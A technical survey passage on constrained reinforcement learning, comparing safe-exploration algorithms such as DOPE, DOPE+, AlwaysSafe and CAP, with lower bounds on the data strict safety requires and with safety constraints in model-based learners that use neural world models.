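Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows the expected cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It estimates costs optimistically, as OptCMDP does, and is pessimistic only in subtracting a safety margin from the budget. Like OptDual-CMDP, it solves a penalised problem before each episode and then adjusts the multiplier. Ordinary dynamic programming can solve the penalised problem, with much less computation than a linear program requires.

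Regret has the same order as for OptPess-LP, and total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on K. The sum of the estimation errors and the final value of the multiplier are both of order √K, but the margins shrink slowly enough for their sum to cancel both. The remaining constant comes from the early episodes, when the margin is still larger than half the gap and the theorem allows the worst possible violation. In the room with 25 positions, g = 1 and δ = 0.05, that phase lasts nearly three trillion episodes.

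The violation bound also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. As with OptDual-CMDP, each episode's policy is deterministic, so the two-route robot can keep exceeding its budget in about one episode in three while the total violation stays bounded. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that measures that don't allow offsetting are much more reasonable, for both reward and cost.

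### DOPE and tighter penalties

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, its regret grew linearly for a long time because it kept choosing the known safe policy. They concluded that a reward bonus alone cannot balance the pessimism about cost. Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), adds a second form of optimism by also letting the planner choose the most favourable transition model among the plausible ones, as in OptCMDP. The true transitions are among these options, so Bura and colleagues can compare the plan with a mixture of π₀ and π⋆ in the true environment in their proof. A favourable model could understate the plan's cost, but the cost penalty is large enough to cover that difference too. The extra freedom requires solving the larger linear program of OptCMDP.

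DOPE's bonus is smaller relative to its cost inflation than OptPess-LP's. It is H/g times the cost inflation for uncertainty about transitions, which is the rate in the mixture argument above, and 3H/g times for uncertainty about costs. DOPE also has tighter error bars, which depend on how much the outcome of a move varies and become very small for predictable moves. On the slow route with its ten fixed spots, the safe policy would pass DOPE's pessimistic test in under a million crossings, compared with more than 900 million for OptPess-LP. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the error bars rather than the second kind of optimism, but the experiments of Bura and colleagues do not separate the two.

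Those experiments used small problems and averaged 20 runs. In one, a base station sends media packets to a device over a fast or a slow service. The agent tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but on average may use the fast service in at most half of the ten steps. DOPE's regret soon slowed from linear to square-root growth, while OptPess-LP had hardly begun to explore. OptCMDP learned fastest but went well over budget. The known safe policy in these comparisons used only a fifth of the budget, which leaves a generous gap.

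Bura and colleagues also varied the safe policy, and found slightly lower regret when it was less cautious. The bound implies higher regret in this case, because a less cautious policy has a smaller gap. Regret probably fell because such a policy earns more reward while the agent is running it. The bound doesn't reflect this because it assumes the largest possible difference in reward.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tightens the penalty further with an algorithm called DOPE+. DOPE's penalty is set as if a wrong prediction of the next state could always change the later cost by the full H. DOPE+ bases the penalty on how much the later cost varies between possible next states. Over an episode, these variances add up to at most about the variance of the total cost, which is of order H², whereas assuming the worst at every step gives H³.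 The smaller sum removes a factor of √H from the regret bound.

The table compares the main terms, using the room of 25 positions and g = 1 as the example. It omits logarithms and constant factors.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Regret bound in the room | Episodes on the safe policy in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | (H³/g) · √(S³AK) | 250,000 · √K | 625 million |
| DOPE | (H³/g) · √(S²AK) | 50,000 · √K | 25 million |
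| DOPE+ | (H^2.5/g) · √(S²AK) | 16,000 · √K | 2.5 million |

When the gap is a fixed share of H, the DOPE+ bound grows with H as slowly as any algorithm's can.

DOPE+ multiplies its main error term by 8√H, while Yu and colleagues give DOPE's factor as 2H, so DOPE+ has the smaller factor only when an episode has more than 16 steps. Their theorem also adds at least 10,000 · H²S²/n to the penalty after n visits. In the room with 25 positions, this term stays above 1 per step for the first 625 million visits. Yu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a three-state problem with 30 steps and 200,000 episodes. Neither violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret. With the theorem's constants, however, the penalty would have stayed above 400 per step throughout, and no plan would have met the budget, so the experiment can hardly have used them.

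Yu and colleagues also found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof needs the penalty never to grow as data comes in, because otherwise the safe policy could pass the pessimistic test and later fail it. But DOPE's penalty depends on the estimated probabilities and can rise when they change. Yu and colleagues replace it with a slightly larger quantity that depends only on the number of visits. The bound still holds, but predictable moves no longer get a smaller penalty. On the slow route, the safe policy would now need more than 100 million crossings to pass.

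### Problems with very many states

OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ all solve linear programs with at least one variable for each combination of step, state and action, which is impractical for problems with millions of states. Kitamura and colleagues consider problems in which f known features describe each state and action, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent can then apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features.

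The mixture argument still works here, but the planning method does not. The algorithm clips every predicted total to the range of possible values, which makes the predictions nonlinear in the occupancy measure, so neither a linear program nor the usual multiplier argument applies. An earlier method for such problems, which allowed constraint violation of order √K, needed computation of order K^H, or 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 episodes of ten steps each.

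Kitamura and colleagues instead compute a *softmax* policy, which takes every action with some probability and strongly favours actions with high scores. An action's score is its optimistic reward, including the enlarged bonus, minus a weight λ times its pessimistic cost. Raising λ shifts the policy from exploration towards safety. The algorithm finds a small λ that keeps the policy's pessimistic cost within budget by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes on the order of H halvings, up to logarithms. If even the largest λ fails, the agent runs the known safe policy.

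Raising λ always makes the softmax policy safer when the values are exact, but it may not when they are estimated. Kitamura and colleagues therefore prove a weaker but still sufficient statement, that the largest λ passes the test once the agent has enough data about the safe policy. The agent then no longer needs to run the safe policy, and the number of episodes in which it does so grows only logarithmically with K.

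Their regret bound is of order (H⁴/g) · √(f⁵K), plus a term of order 1/g², and does not depend on the number of states. They were the first in this setting to combine safety in every episode, regret of order √K and manageable computation. For simplicity, they assume that the agent knows the reward and cost functions and learns only the transitions.

They left open whether the factor 1/g in front of √K is necessary. For finite problems, Zuo and Stradi have since reduced this factor by searching for a safe policy with a larger gap.

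### Running the mixture

Zuo and Stradi also analyse an earlier algorithm, S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), in which the agent actually runs a mixture. S-OPS plans with optimistic cost estimates, so π⋆ always remains among the planner's options and the first step of the regret proof needs no repair. Because the plan may be unsafe, at the start of each episode the agent picks the known safe policy with some probability and the plan otherwise. It sets that probability using pessimistic cost estimates.

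Suppose the two-route robot knows that the slow route causes no bumps and the fast route causes between 2.7 and 3.3. The optimistic plan takes the fast route 37% of the time, which could cause up to 1.22 bumps per episode on average. To be sure of meeting the budget, the robot has to replace the plan with the slow route 18% of the time, so it takes the fast route in 30% of episodes. A pessimistic planner would also take the fast route in 30% of episodes, but the two methods can choose differently in a room with more routes.

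Uncertainty now reduces reward through the episodes spent on the safe policy. When the gap is small, the agent must use the safe policy often, so it seldom runs the plan from which it would learn. Zuo and Stradi show that the regret bound does not count this twice, once for the lost reward and once for the slow learning, because the probability of running the plan also scales down the weight of the plan's uncertainty in the bound. The bound for S-OPS therefore grows only in proportion to 1/g, even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

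### Knowing what causes the cost instead of a safe policy

Other kinds of prior knowledge can be useful besides a safe policy. Zheng and Ratliff had given the agent both a safe policy and a complete model of the transitions, leaving only rewards and costs to learn. In AlwaysSafe, Simão and colleagues require neither, but they assume an exact model of the part of the environment that affects cost.

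This smaller model treats each group of states as a single state. Two states can share a group only if every action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each group. If several variables describe a state, a designer can keep those that influence the cost, directly or through other variables, and drop the rest. The model exactly predicts the expected cost of any policy that acts the same way in all states of a group. The agent can therefore find a safe policy before its first episode, without knowing the full environment.

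Such a policy may earn too little, as one of their examples shows. With probability 0.9, the agent enters a room where a risky action earns 1 and costs 1, and a careful action earns and costs nothing. Otherwise it enters a room where the careful action earns 1 at no cost, and the risky action costs 1 and earns nothing. The cost budget is 0.1. The cost depends only on the action, so the small model leaves out which room the agent is in. A policy based on it can take the risky action 10% of the time in both rooms, which earns 0.18. A policy that distinguishes the rooms can take the risky action about 11% of the time in the first room and never in the second, which earns 0.2.

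To use the better kind of policy, the agent has to know how often it enters the first room. If it optimistically assumes a probability of 0.8 when the true value is 0.9, it takes the risky action there 12.5% of the time, and its true expected cost is 0.1125. AlwaysSafe therefore runs the detailed policy only if it meets the budget under every plausible transition model, and otherwise falls back on the policy from the small model.

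In its simplest form, this test may never accept the detailed policy, because the best policy uses almost the whole budget and even slight uncertainty pushes its worst-case cost over the limit. Simão and colleagues therefore added a version that lowers the planning budget step by step until the detailed policy passes. In two small test problems, averaged over 100 runs, only this version both stayed safe and reached the best reward. Always planning with 90% of the budget was also safe but earned less reward.

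In a third test, the agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff, and walking near the edge had a cost. OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe never did, and it lost less reward because the limit kept it away from moves that were bad anyway. Every variable affected the cost in this test, so the small model was as large as the full one. The agent therefore knew how the whole grid worked and had little left to discover.

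Simão and colleagues prove that AlwaysSafe is safe, but not a regret bound. They conjecture one only for an agent that always runs the detailed policy, which may exceed the budget. Lowering the planning budget can exclude π⋆ just as inflated costs do, and AlwaysSafe has no enlarged reward bonus to compensate. Bura and colleagues tested two versions of it on a three-state problem, and neither showed square-root regret within the length of the experiment. Simão and colleagues had seen the step-by-step version reach the optimum within 100 episodes on a similar problem. They had tightened the error bars for their experiments, which may explain the difference.

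## How much more data strict safety needs

OptPess-LP and its successors need millions of episodes even in a small room, and their regret bounds grow as the safety gap shrinks. Better algorithms could need less data, but some of the requirement is unavoidable, because researchers have proved lower bounds on the data that any algorithm needs if its policy may never exceed the budget.

### Allowing a small violation or none

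Suppose at first that only the final policy has to be safe, for example because the agent trains in a simulator. The designer accepts a loss of ε in expected reward. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy π may also exceed the budget by ε:

R(π) ≥ R(π⋆) − ε and C(π) ≤ d + ε.

*Strict feasibility* keeps the same reward condition but requires C(π) ≤ d with no violation allowed. An algorithm's *sample complexity* is the amount of data it needs to meet such a requirement with high probability.

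With a relaxed limit, the tolerance allows for estimation errors. Suppose the agent estimates the expected cost of each policy to within ε/2 and plans with a budget of d + ε/2. The best policy π⋆ fits this budget even if its cost is overestimated by ε/2, so the agent gives up no reward out of caution. The policy it picks exceeds the true budget d by at most ε. Both results hold regardless of the size of the safety gap.

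With a strict limit, the agent has to plan with a budget of d − m, where the margin m covers the estimation error. This margin can cost up to mH/g in reward, where g is the gap of the safest policy. To lose at most ε, the agent can therefore afford a margin of only about εg/H, and it must estimate costs that precisely. Errors shrink like 1/√n, so a precision of ε takes about 1/ε² samples and a precision of εg/H takes about H²/(g²ε²). Strict safety thus multiplies the data by about

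H²/g².

With ten steps and a gap of 1, the factor is 100. With a gap of 0.1, it is 10,000.

This is a worst case, because with a straight trade-off curve a margin m reduces performance by only the multiplier times m. The table applies this to three versions of the two-route room, all with a budget of 1. It assumes ε = 0.1 and an error of 1/√n after n crossings, ignoring small constant factors.

| Fast route | Slow route | Gap | Multiplier | Crossings, relaxed limit | Crossings, strict limit | Strict limit, designer knows only H and g |
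|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 10, 3 bumps | Earns 4, no bumps | 1 | 2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Earns 10, 1.1 bumps | Earns 4, 0.9 bumps | 0.1 | 30 | 100 | 90,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Earns 10, 1.1 bumps | Earns 9.9, 0.9 bumps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

### Why no algorithm can avoid the factor

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, illustrate the difficulty with a single decision between two actions. One earns H but exceeds the budget by g, while the other earns nothing and stays g below it. The best policy within the budget takes each action half the time and earns H/2 on average.

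Suppose the agent cannot tell whether the second action stays below the budget by g or only by g − e. To be safe in both cases, it must take that action with probability g/(2g − e), which is slightly more than half. If the true margin is g, the agent loses about He/(4g) in reward by being this cautious. With H = 10, g = 0.1 and e = 0.01 bumps, the loss is about 0.25 units of reward. To keep the loss below ε, the agent must distinguish two averages that differ by about 4gε/H, which takes a number of samples proportional to H²/(g²ε²). An agent with a relaxed limit can choose each action with probability one half in both cases, because it then exceeds the budget by at most e/2.

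The full proof places a difference of this kind in one of the S × A combinations of state and action. At the end of each branch of a tree, the agent can enter a rewarding state, and one action there may keep it in that state very slightly longer than the others. An agent that only maximises reward could ignore such a small difference. Under a strict limit, however, the difference changes how often the agent may enter the state, so any algorithm has to test all S × A combinations closely enough to find it.

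### The proven rates

Vaswani and colleagues work with discounted problems and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws equally many samples for each state and action, builds one estimated model, and solves a series of penalised problems while adjusting the multiplier. It returns a random mixture of the resulting policies. For a relaxed limit, the same algorithm loosens the budget by 3ε/8, and for a strict one it tightens the budget by a small fixed fraction of εg/H. Here H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and g is the gap in discounted total cost.

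With a relaxed limit, the algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² samples, which is also the best possible rate without any constraint. With a strict limit, it needs about SAH⁵/(g²ε²), and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. Strict safety therefore takes about H²/g² times as many samples, as in the informal argument. The designer doesn't have to know the gap g in advance, since about SAH³/g² extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two.

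An agent without a simulator has to travel to a state before it can learn about it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) nevertheless proves the same two rates for learning in episodes of H steps, counted in episodes instead of samples. Its margin is εg/(2H). Ignoring logarithms and constants, for a room with 25 positions, four moves, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.1, the relaxed rate is 10 million episodes. The strict rate is a billion episodes for a gap of 1 and 100 billion for a gap of 0.1.

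Their proof had to replace a step that works only without constraints. A standard sharp analysis relies on the best policy also being the best way to continue from every state. The best constrained policy lacks this property, as the example of the robot with two doors showed. Liu, Li and Yang therefore plan only with penalised rewards, for which working backwards is valid. To limit how many different plans the proof has to cover, they round the multiplier to a finite grid and update the model only when the number of visits to some combination of step, state and action has doubled.

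The lower bound for learning with a simulator carries over to learning in episodes, which cannot be easier because an agent with a simulator can imitate episodes. Translating the bound from discounted to episodic problems takes some care, because an episode contains H samples and the transition probabilities may differ at every step. These two differences cancel in the known rates for unconstrained problems.

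Wei, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study tasks that never end, where reward and cost are long-run averages per step. Let W be the largest difference the starting state can make to total reward after subtracting the long-run average (the paper calls this H, but it is not the H used above). Let B be an upper bound on the expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and let ḡ be the gap in average cost per step. The rates are then SA(B + W)/ε² for a relaxed limit and SA(B + W)/(ḡ²ε²) for a strict one.

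The extra factor is now 1/ḡ², without H². Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a margin m reduces the reward by at most m/ḡ instead of mH/g. A gap of 0.1 bumps over ten steps is 0.01 per step, so the factor is again 10,000.

The published version states a lower bound that fully matches the strict rate. Wei, Li and Yang narrowed the claims in a revised version. The upper bounds now require a condition on how much each policy's discounted value varies. The part of the lower bound that involves W holds for every algorithm, but the part that involves B holds only for algorithms that sample all states and actions equally often. An algorithm that chooses where to sample might therefore do better when B is large.

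### When the price is lower

A lower bound of this kind means that no algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed on every problem in a class with less data, but a particular room may need less. In the third room of the table, strict safety needs no extra data even though the gap is only 0.1, because the slow route yields nearly as much reward as the fast one. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues would not benefit from this, since it sets its margin and number of samples in advance from H and g.

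Prior knowledge can also reduce the amount of data needed. The factor H²/g² comes from uncertainty about cost, so a designer who can supply exact costs for every policy needs no margin. AlwaysSafe uses partial knowledge of this kind. Regularities in the environment can help too, because data from one state improves the estimates for others. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the relaxed and strict requirements for problems in which known features describe the environment.

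Having several constraints can increase the amount of data needed. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the gap as the largest margin any policy can achieve on its tightest constraint. If the policy that achieves it is one bump below its collision budget but only 0.01 below its energy budget, the gap is 0.01.

As with OptCMDP, a designer can accept a lower reward instead of collecting more data, by taking an algorithm for relaxed limits and tightening its budget by ε. With ε = 0.1, this lowers the best achievable reward by 0.2 in the first room of the table. In the second room, it leaves only the slow route, and the reward falls from 7 to 4.

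### Safety while the agent collects data

Liu, Li and Yang prove zero constraint violation only for a random draw from all the policies the agent used. During learning, they bound only the total violation, in which safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. A robot that has to learn in a real room may need every episode to be safe.

Zuo and Stradi prove their lower bound for that case using problems with one decision and three actions. The bound depends on the safest policy's gap, g, and on the gap of the policy the agent knows at the start, g₀. In their first pair of problems, an attractive action either meets the budget or exceeds it by a small amount x. Until the agent can tell which, it must take other actions with a probability of at least x/(x + g) in every episode. Over K episodes it cannot detect a difference much smaller than 1/√K, so it gives up the attractive action in about √K/g episodes.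 With g = 0.5 and 10,000 episodes, x is about 0.01, and the agent gives up the attractive action in about 2% of episodes, or 200.

The second part of the bound, 1/(g₀g), reflects how slowly the agent can experiment. The known policy always has the same cost, so the agent learns nothing about the other actions by running it. Suppose an untested action may exceed the budget by g, with g = 0.1 and g₀ = 0.01. The agent can then try it in only about 9% of episodes. It needs about 1/g² = 100 trials to learn whether the action is safe, and these take about 1,100 episodes.

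Dividing these losses by K gives the average loss per episode, and from that the number of episodes needed to reduce it to ε. The first part requires about 1/(g²ε²) episodes, the same dependence on the gap as for a safe final policy. The second requires about 1/(g₀gε), which is larger only if g₀ is below gε. So unless the known policy is barely safe, keeping every episode safe does not change how the amount of data depends on the gap and ε in these small problems.

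For larger problems, converting the regret bound of DOPE+ into a number of episodes in the same way gives S²AH⁵/(g²ε²), where g is now the gap of the known policy. If that policy is also the safest one, this is S times the rate of Liu, Li and Yang, or 25 times in the room with 25 positions. The extra factor may come from the analysis, since sharper proofs removed a factor of the same size for unconstrained learning.

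### Limits at every step

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires each step to stay within a cost limit. The agent starts with a known safe way of acting and knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. If it didn't know which states were possible, it would have to risk an unsafe state or avoid an action that might be the best one. Further assumptions imply that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences.

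The safety parameter, Δ, is the room the known behaviour leaves under the limit, less an allowance for how much costs differ between possible next states. With f features describing the environment, Shi and colleagues prove that any safe algorithm can have a regret of at least the larger of

fH√K/(16√2) and H/(24Δ²),

once K is large enough. With five features, ten steps and Δ = 0.01, the second term is about 4,200, and the first overtakes it only after about 3.6 million episodes.

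Some loss of order 1/Δ² is therefore unavoidable, but in the lower bound it does not grow with the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of order H³√(f³K)/Δ for their algorithm, in which 1/Δ multiplies √K. They describe the two bounds as matching up to a factor of about H²√f. For long runs, this omits a factor of 1/Δ, which is 100 in the example, and they do not establish whether a better algorithm could remove it.

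## Adding a constraint to learners with neural world models

The safety proofs so far rest on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot with a camera or continuous joint angles practically never meets the same state twice, so these counts are not useful. Such robots can instead use neural networks to predict what happens next, and learn mostly from those predictions. But the predictions do not come with error bars that provably contain the true values, so a policy that looks safe in the model may be unsafe on the real robot.

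### Learning in an imagined environment

A *world model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. The learner acts in the real environment, fits the model to the recorded data, improves its policy on trajectories that the model generates, and repeats the cycle.

PETS (Chua and colleagues, 2018) trains an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the environment, and disagreement between the networks serves as a measure of model uncertainty. PETS simulates many action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again at the next step. MBPO (Janner and colleagues, 2019) trains a policy on short simulated trajectories that start from recorded real states. Dreamer (Hafner and colleagues,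 2019) compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts only how that list changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that a policy trained this way may run without the model once deployed, but it can keep the biases it learned from simulated experience.

A cost limit also requires a cost predictor and a constraint solver, such as one that uses a Lagrange multiplier. The predictor may be a formula that the designer supplies or another network trained on recorded costs. The solver enforces Ĉ(π) ≤ d, where Ĉ(π) is the expected cost of policy π in the model, but the designer wants C(π) ≤ d.

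### How small errors grow

The learner imagines a trajectory by feeding each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. If every step has a 1% chance of leaving the true path, the chance of having left it is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. Later errors may also be larger, because the model is now predicting from states unlike any in its data.

One remedy is to train the model on its own multi-step predictions instead of on single recorded steps. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this on recordings of a four-legged robot, holding out each of ten episodes in turn. Over 368 steps, the model trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of the model trained on multi-step predictions. The single-step model was slightly more accurate over one step, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to which model to plan with.

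MBPO's remedy is to keep imagined trajectories short. This has a drawback for cost, because the total leaves out any harm that happens after the trajectory ends unless that harm is estimated separately.

### How the optimiser finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a room has 100 fast routes, each of which causes three bumps. The model's predictions are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of about one bump. The chance that the model predicts at most one bump is about 2% for any single route, but about 90% for at least one of the 100. If it does, a planner with a budget of one bump will pick such a route and take it every time, so the robot goes over budget by two bumps even though the model has no overall bias.

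When the agent takes a route whose cost the model underestimates, it collects data that correct the prediction. The planner can then choose another route whose cost the model underestimates. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nothing in ordinary prediction tasks selects for the model's errors in this way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when their order in the true environment is reversed. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

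The damage varies in practice. In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) reports that a policy trained without a penalty for uncertainty earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated results but reduced the imagined reward. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual reward when swinging up a two-link pendulum, which it attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step.

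### A bound on the missing cost

How far can the true cost exceed the predicted one? Let ε_h be the model's error at step h, defined as the smallest share of probability one would have to move to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the true one. Follow a policy in the model up to step h, and then switch to the real room. Switching one step earlier changes only the prediction at that step. It affects at most a share ε_h of the outcomes, and each of the H − h steps still to come can add at most 1 to the cost. Adding up these changes gives

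C(π) − Ĉ(π) ≤ sum over h of (H − h) · Ê[ε_h],

where Ê is the average over trajectories in the model. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the right-hand side is at most εH(H − 1)/2. This assumes that the agent knows what each state and action costs and errs only about what happens next.

For the ten-step robot with an error of 1% per step, the true cost can exceed the prediction by up to 0.45 bumps. To be sure of staying within a budget of 1, the robot has to plan for 0.55. In the two-route room, where each unit of margin reduces reward by 2, this lowers the expected reward from 6 to 5.1. But the bound on the excess grows with the square of the horizon. In the Safety Gym tasks, which have 1,000 steps, an error of 0.005% per step allows an excess of 25, which is as large as the limit itself.

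This measure of error is also too strict for much of robotics. If a joint moves to one exact angle and the model predicts a narrow bell curve around it, the two distributions do not overlap and ε is 1. The proof can use a less strict measure, based on the distance between the predicted and true positions, if the expected future cost changes smoothly with position. That cost may not change smoothly near an obstacle, where a centimetre can separate a near miss from a collision.

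### CPO with imagined data

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, combined an ensemble with CPO. Their method, CMBPO, comes with a bound that starts from the true cost of the current policy and uses the model only to predict how the cost will change. If the policy does not change, model errors do no harm. For long horizons, the new policy π′ satisfies approximately

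C(π′) ≤ C(π) + predicted change + 4δH²(x² + 2xm).

Here x is the largest change in action probabilities, m is the model's largest error, and δ is the most one step can change the model's estimate of total cost. If H = 100, δ = 1, and x and m are both 1%, the last term is 12, compared with a worst possible total cost of 100.

The program does not enforce this inequality, because the maximum over all states cannot be computed and the true model error is unknown. Zanger and colleagues replace the maximum with averages over imagined states, and the true error with the average disagreement between the ensemble's predictions. They keep this disagreement below a limit by mixing real data into the training set, and they end each imagined trajectory once its accumulated disagreement reaches a second limit. The designer supplies the cost function as a formula, so it adds no learning error of its own.

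In the tests, simulated robots had to run without approaching walls, without getting too close to a moving object, or within a circular corridor. CMBPO reached the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The table shows each method's total cost, in thousands, before it first produced a policy that met the limit and earned a given reward.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier |
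|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot between walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Two-legged runner behind a moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Four-legged robot in a circular corridor | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less steadily than the safe model-free methods while learning, but it did less harm in total because it learned much sooner. These results are averages over four runs for CMBPO and two for the others. Ending imagined trajectories based on disagreement between the models clearly helped. When Zanger and colleagues instead lengthened the trajectories on a fixed schedule, value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, CMBPO performed poorly, which they attribute to partly hidden states and strong correlations between the variables.

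### PPO with a multiplier and short imagined episodes

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier inside an ensemble of neural world models. They kept training the policy on the same models as long as it improved in enough of them, then collected new data.

These learners imagine episodes that are shorter than the real ones, so the model underestimates total cost. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that shrinking the budget in proportion, to a tenth if an imagined episode is a tenth as long, still led to violations because the model's predictions contain errors. They therefore multiply the budget by an even smaller factor, which has to be chosen by trial and error. Too large a factor allows violations, and too small a factor leaves the robot with little reward.

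Jayant and Bhatnagar tested the method on two Safety Gym navigation tasks with 15 hazards instead of the usual ten, using eight runs and a cost limit of 18. They also changed the robots' sensor readings to make the model easier to learn. The method took 450,000 steps to match the reward that model-free PPO with a multiplier reached in about two million, and it reduced the total number of hazard violations by about 60%. They do not prove a safety guarantee. They also explain that safe exploration makes it harder to learn a good model, because a cautious robot visits fewer kinds of states in the same amount of data. They saw this most clearly with Safety Gym's four-legged robot.

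### SafeDreamer and later latent models

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost predictor to the third version of Dreamer. One variant plans at every step. It samples many action sequences, predicts their rewards and costs, and scales each predicted cost up to the length of a full episode. If enough sequences are under the limit, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and after several rounds the robot carries out the first action. A second variant adds a multiplier to this planner. A third uses a multiplier to train a policy on imagined 15-step trajectories, so the robot does not have to plan while moving.

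On five camera-based navigation tasks, after two million steps, the third variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained version of Dreamer, at 94.3% lower cost. A robot that stands still in these tasks has no cost, so a low cost means more when the robot also earns reward. The planning variant did better among moving obstacles, while the trained policy did better at a precise pushing task.

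The evidence for SafeDreamer is experimental. Its planner compares the predicted cost with the limit and makes no allowance for model error, so its safety depends on how well the model represents hazards. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the latent state and the training signal for reconstructing images greatly affected how far costs fell. This is probably because, as Wang and colleagues describe, a latent state can contain everything needed to predict reward but omit a detail that distinguishes a safe action from a dangerous one.

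*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to larger robot policies, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into actions. It trains them on imagined trajectories under a limit on cost, and counts an attempt as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without a collision.

### Inflating the predicted cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound on missing cost into a penalty. Their method, CAP, keeps the original reward but replaces the cost of each state and action with

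c(s,a) + γβ · u(s,a).

Here γ is the discount factor, β is an upper limit on the expected future cost from any state, and u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action. The total penalty along an imagined trajectory is then at least as large as the possible gap between true and predicted cost. Therefore any policy, optimal or not, whose inflated cost is within budget in the model is also within budget in the real environment.

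For a finite problem, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u. With S states, A actions, K episodes and n visits to the state and action in question, it is

u(s,a) = √( S · ln(4KSA/δ) / (8n) ).

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that solves the inflated problem during the K episodes is safe. The result requires finitely many states and actions, known costs, a valid limit β and an exact solution of a linear program.

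The theorem's guarantee also requires the inflated problem to have a solution. In the room with 25 positions and four moves, with γ = 0.9 (an effective horizon of ten steps), β = 10, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty per step is about 68/√n, so even a route without any bumps has an inflated cost of 679/√n. This falls to the budget of 1 only when the robot has taken every action along the route about 460,000 times. Until there is that much data for some policy, the inflated problem has no solution, so there is no policy for the theorem to certify. CAP collects its first data with a random policy, which the theorem does not cover.

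The theorem also gives no guarantee about reward. CAP lacks an enlarged reward bonus like OptPess-LP's, so its conservatism can keep it from ever trying the best policy.

### Adjusting the penalty from observed cost

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proven penalty is too large to use. In finite problems they replace it with κ/√n, and with neural networks they use κ times a measure of uncertainty from the ensemble. After each episode they adjust the weight κ:

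κ ← κ + α · (observed cost − budget),

with zero as the minimum and α as a step size. They call this a proportional-integral controller, but the formula contains only the integral part, so it works like the ordinary update of a Lagrange multiplier.

The theorem does not cover the algorithm with this step. It requires the penalty to be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, but the update keeps lowering κ until the real cost reaches the limit. Suppose the model predicts two bumps for the robot's fast route instead of the true three, and the uncertainty measure for that route is 1. The inflated cost is then 2 + κ, and the robot takes the fast route with probability 1/(2 + κ). Any κ of at least 1 is safe. Suppose also that κ starts at 2, α is 1, and the model stays fixed. The robot at first takes the fast route one time in four, and its true expected cost is 0.75.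 Each time it takes the slow route, it observes no bumps and κ drops by 1. Two slow crossings in a row, which have a probability of one half, lower κ to 0. The robot then takes the fast route half the time, and its true expected cost is 1.5.

A smaller step size would average out more of this chance variation. Ma and colleagues estimate cost from a single episode in their neural-network tests. But even a perfect measurement would cover only the states the robot visits, while κ is a single number for the whole environment. So a weight that is large enough in familiar states may be too small where the model is less accurate.

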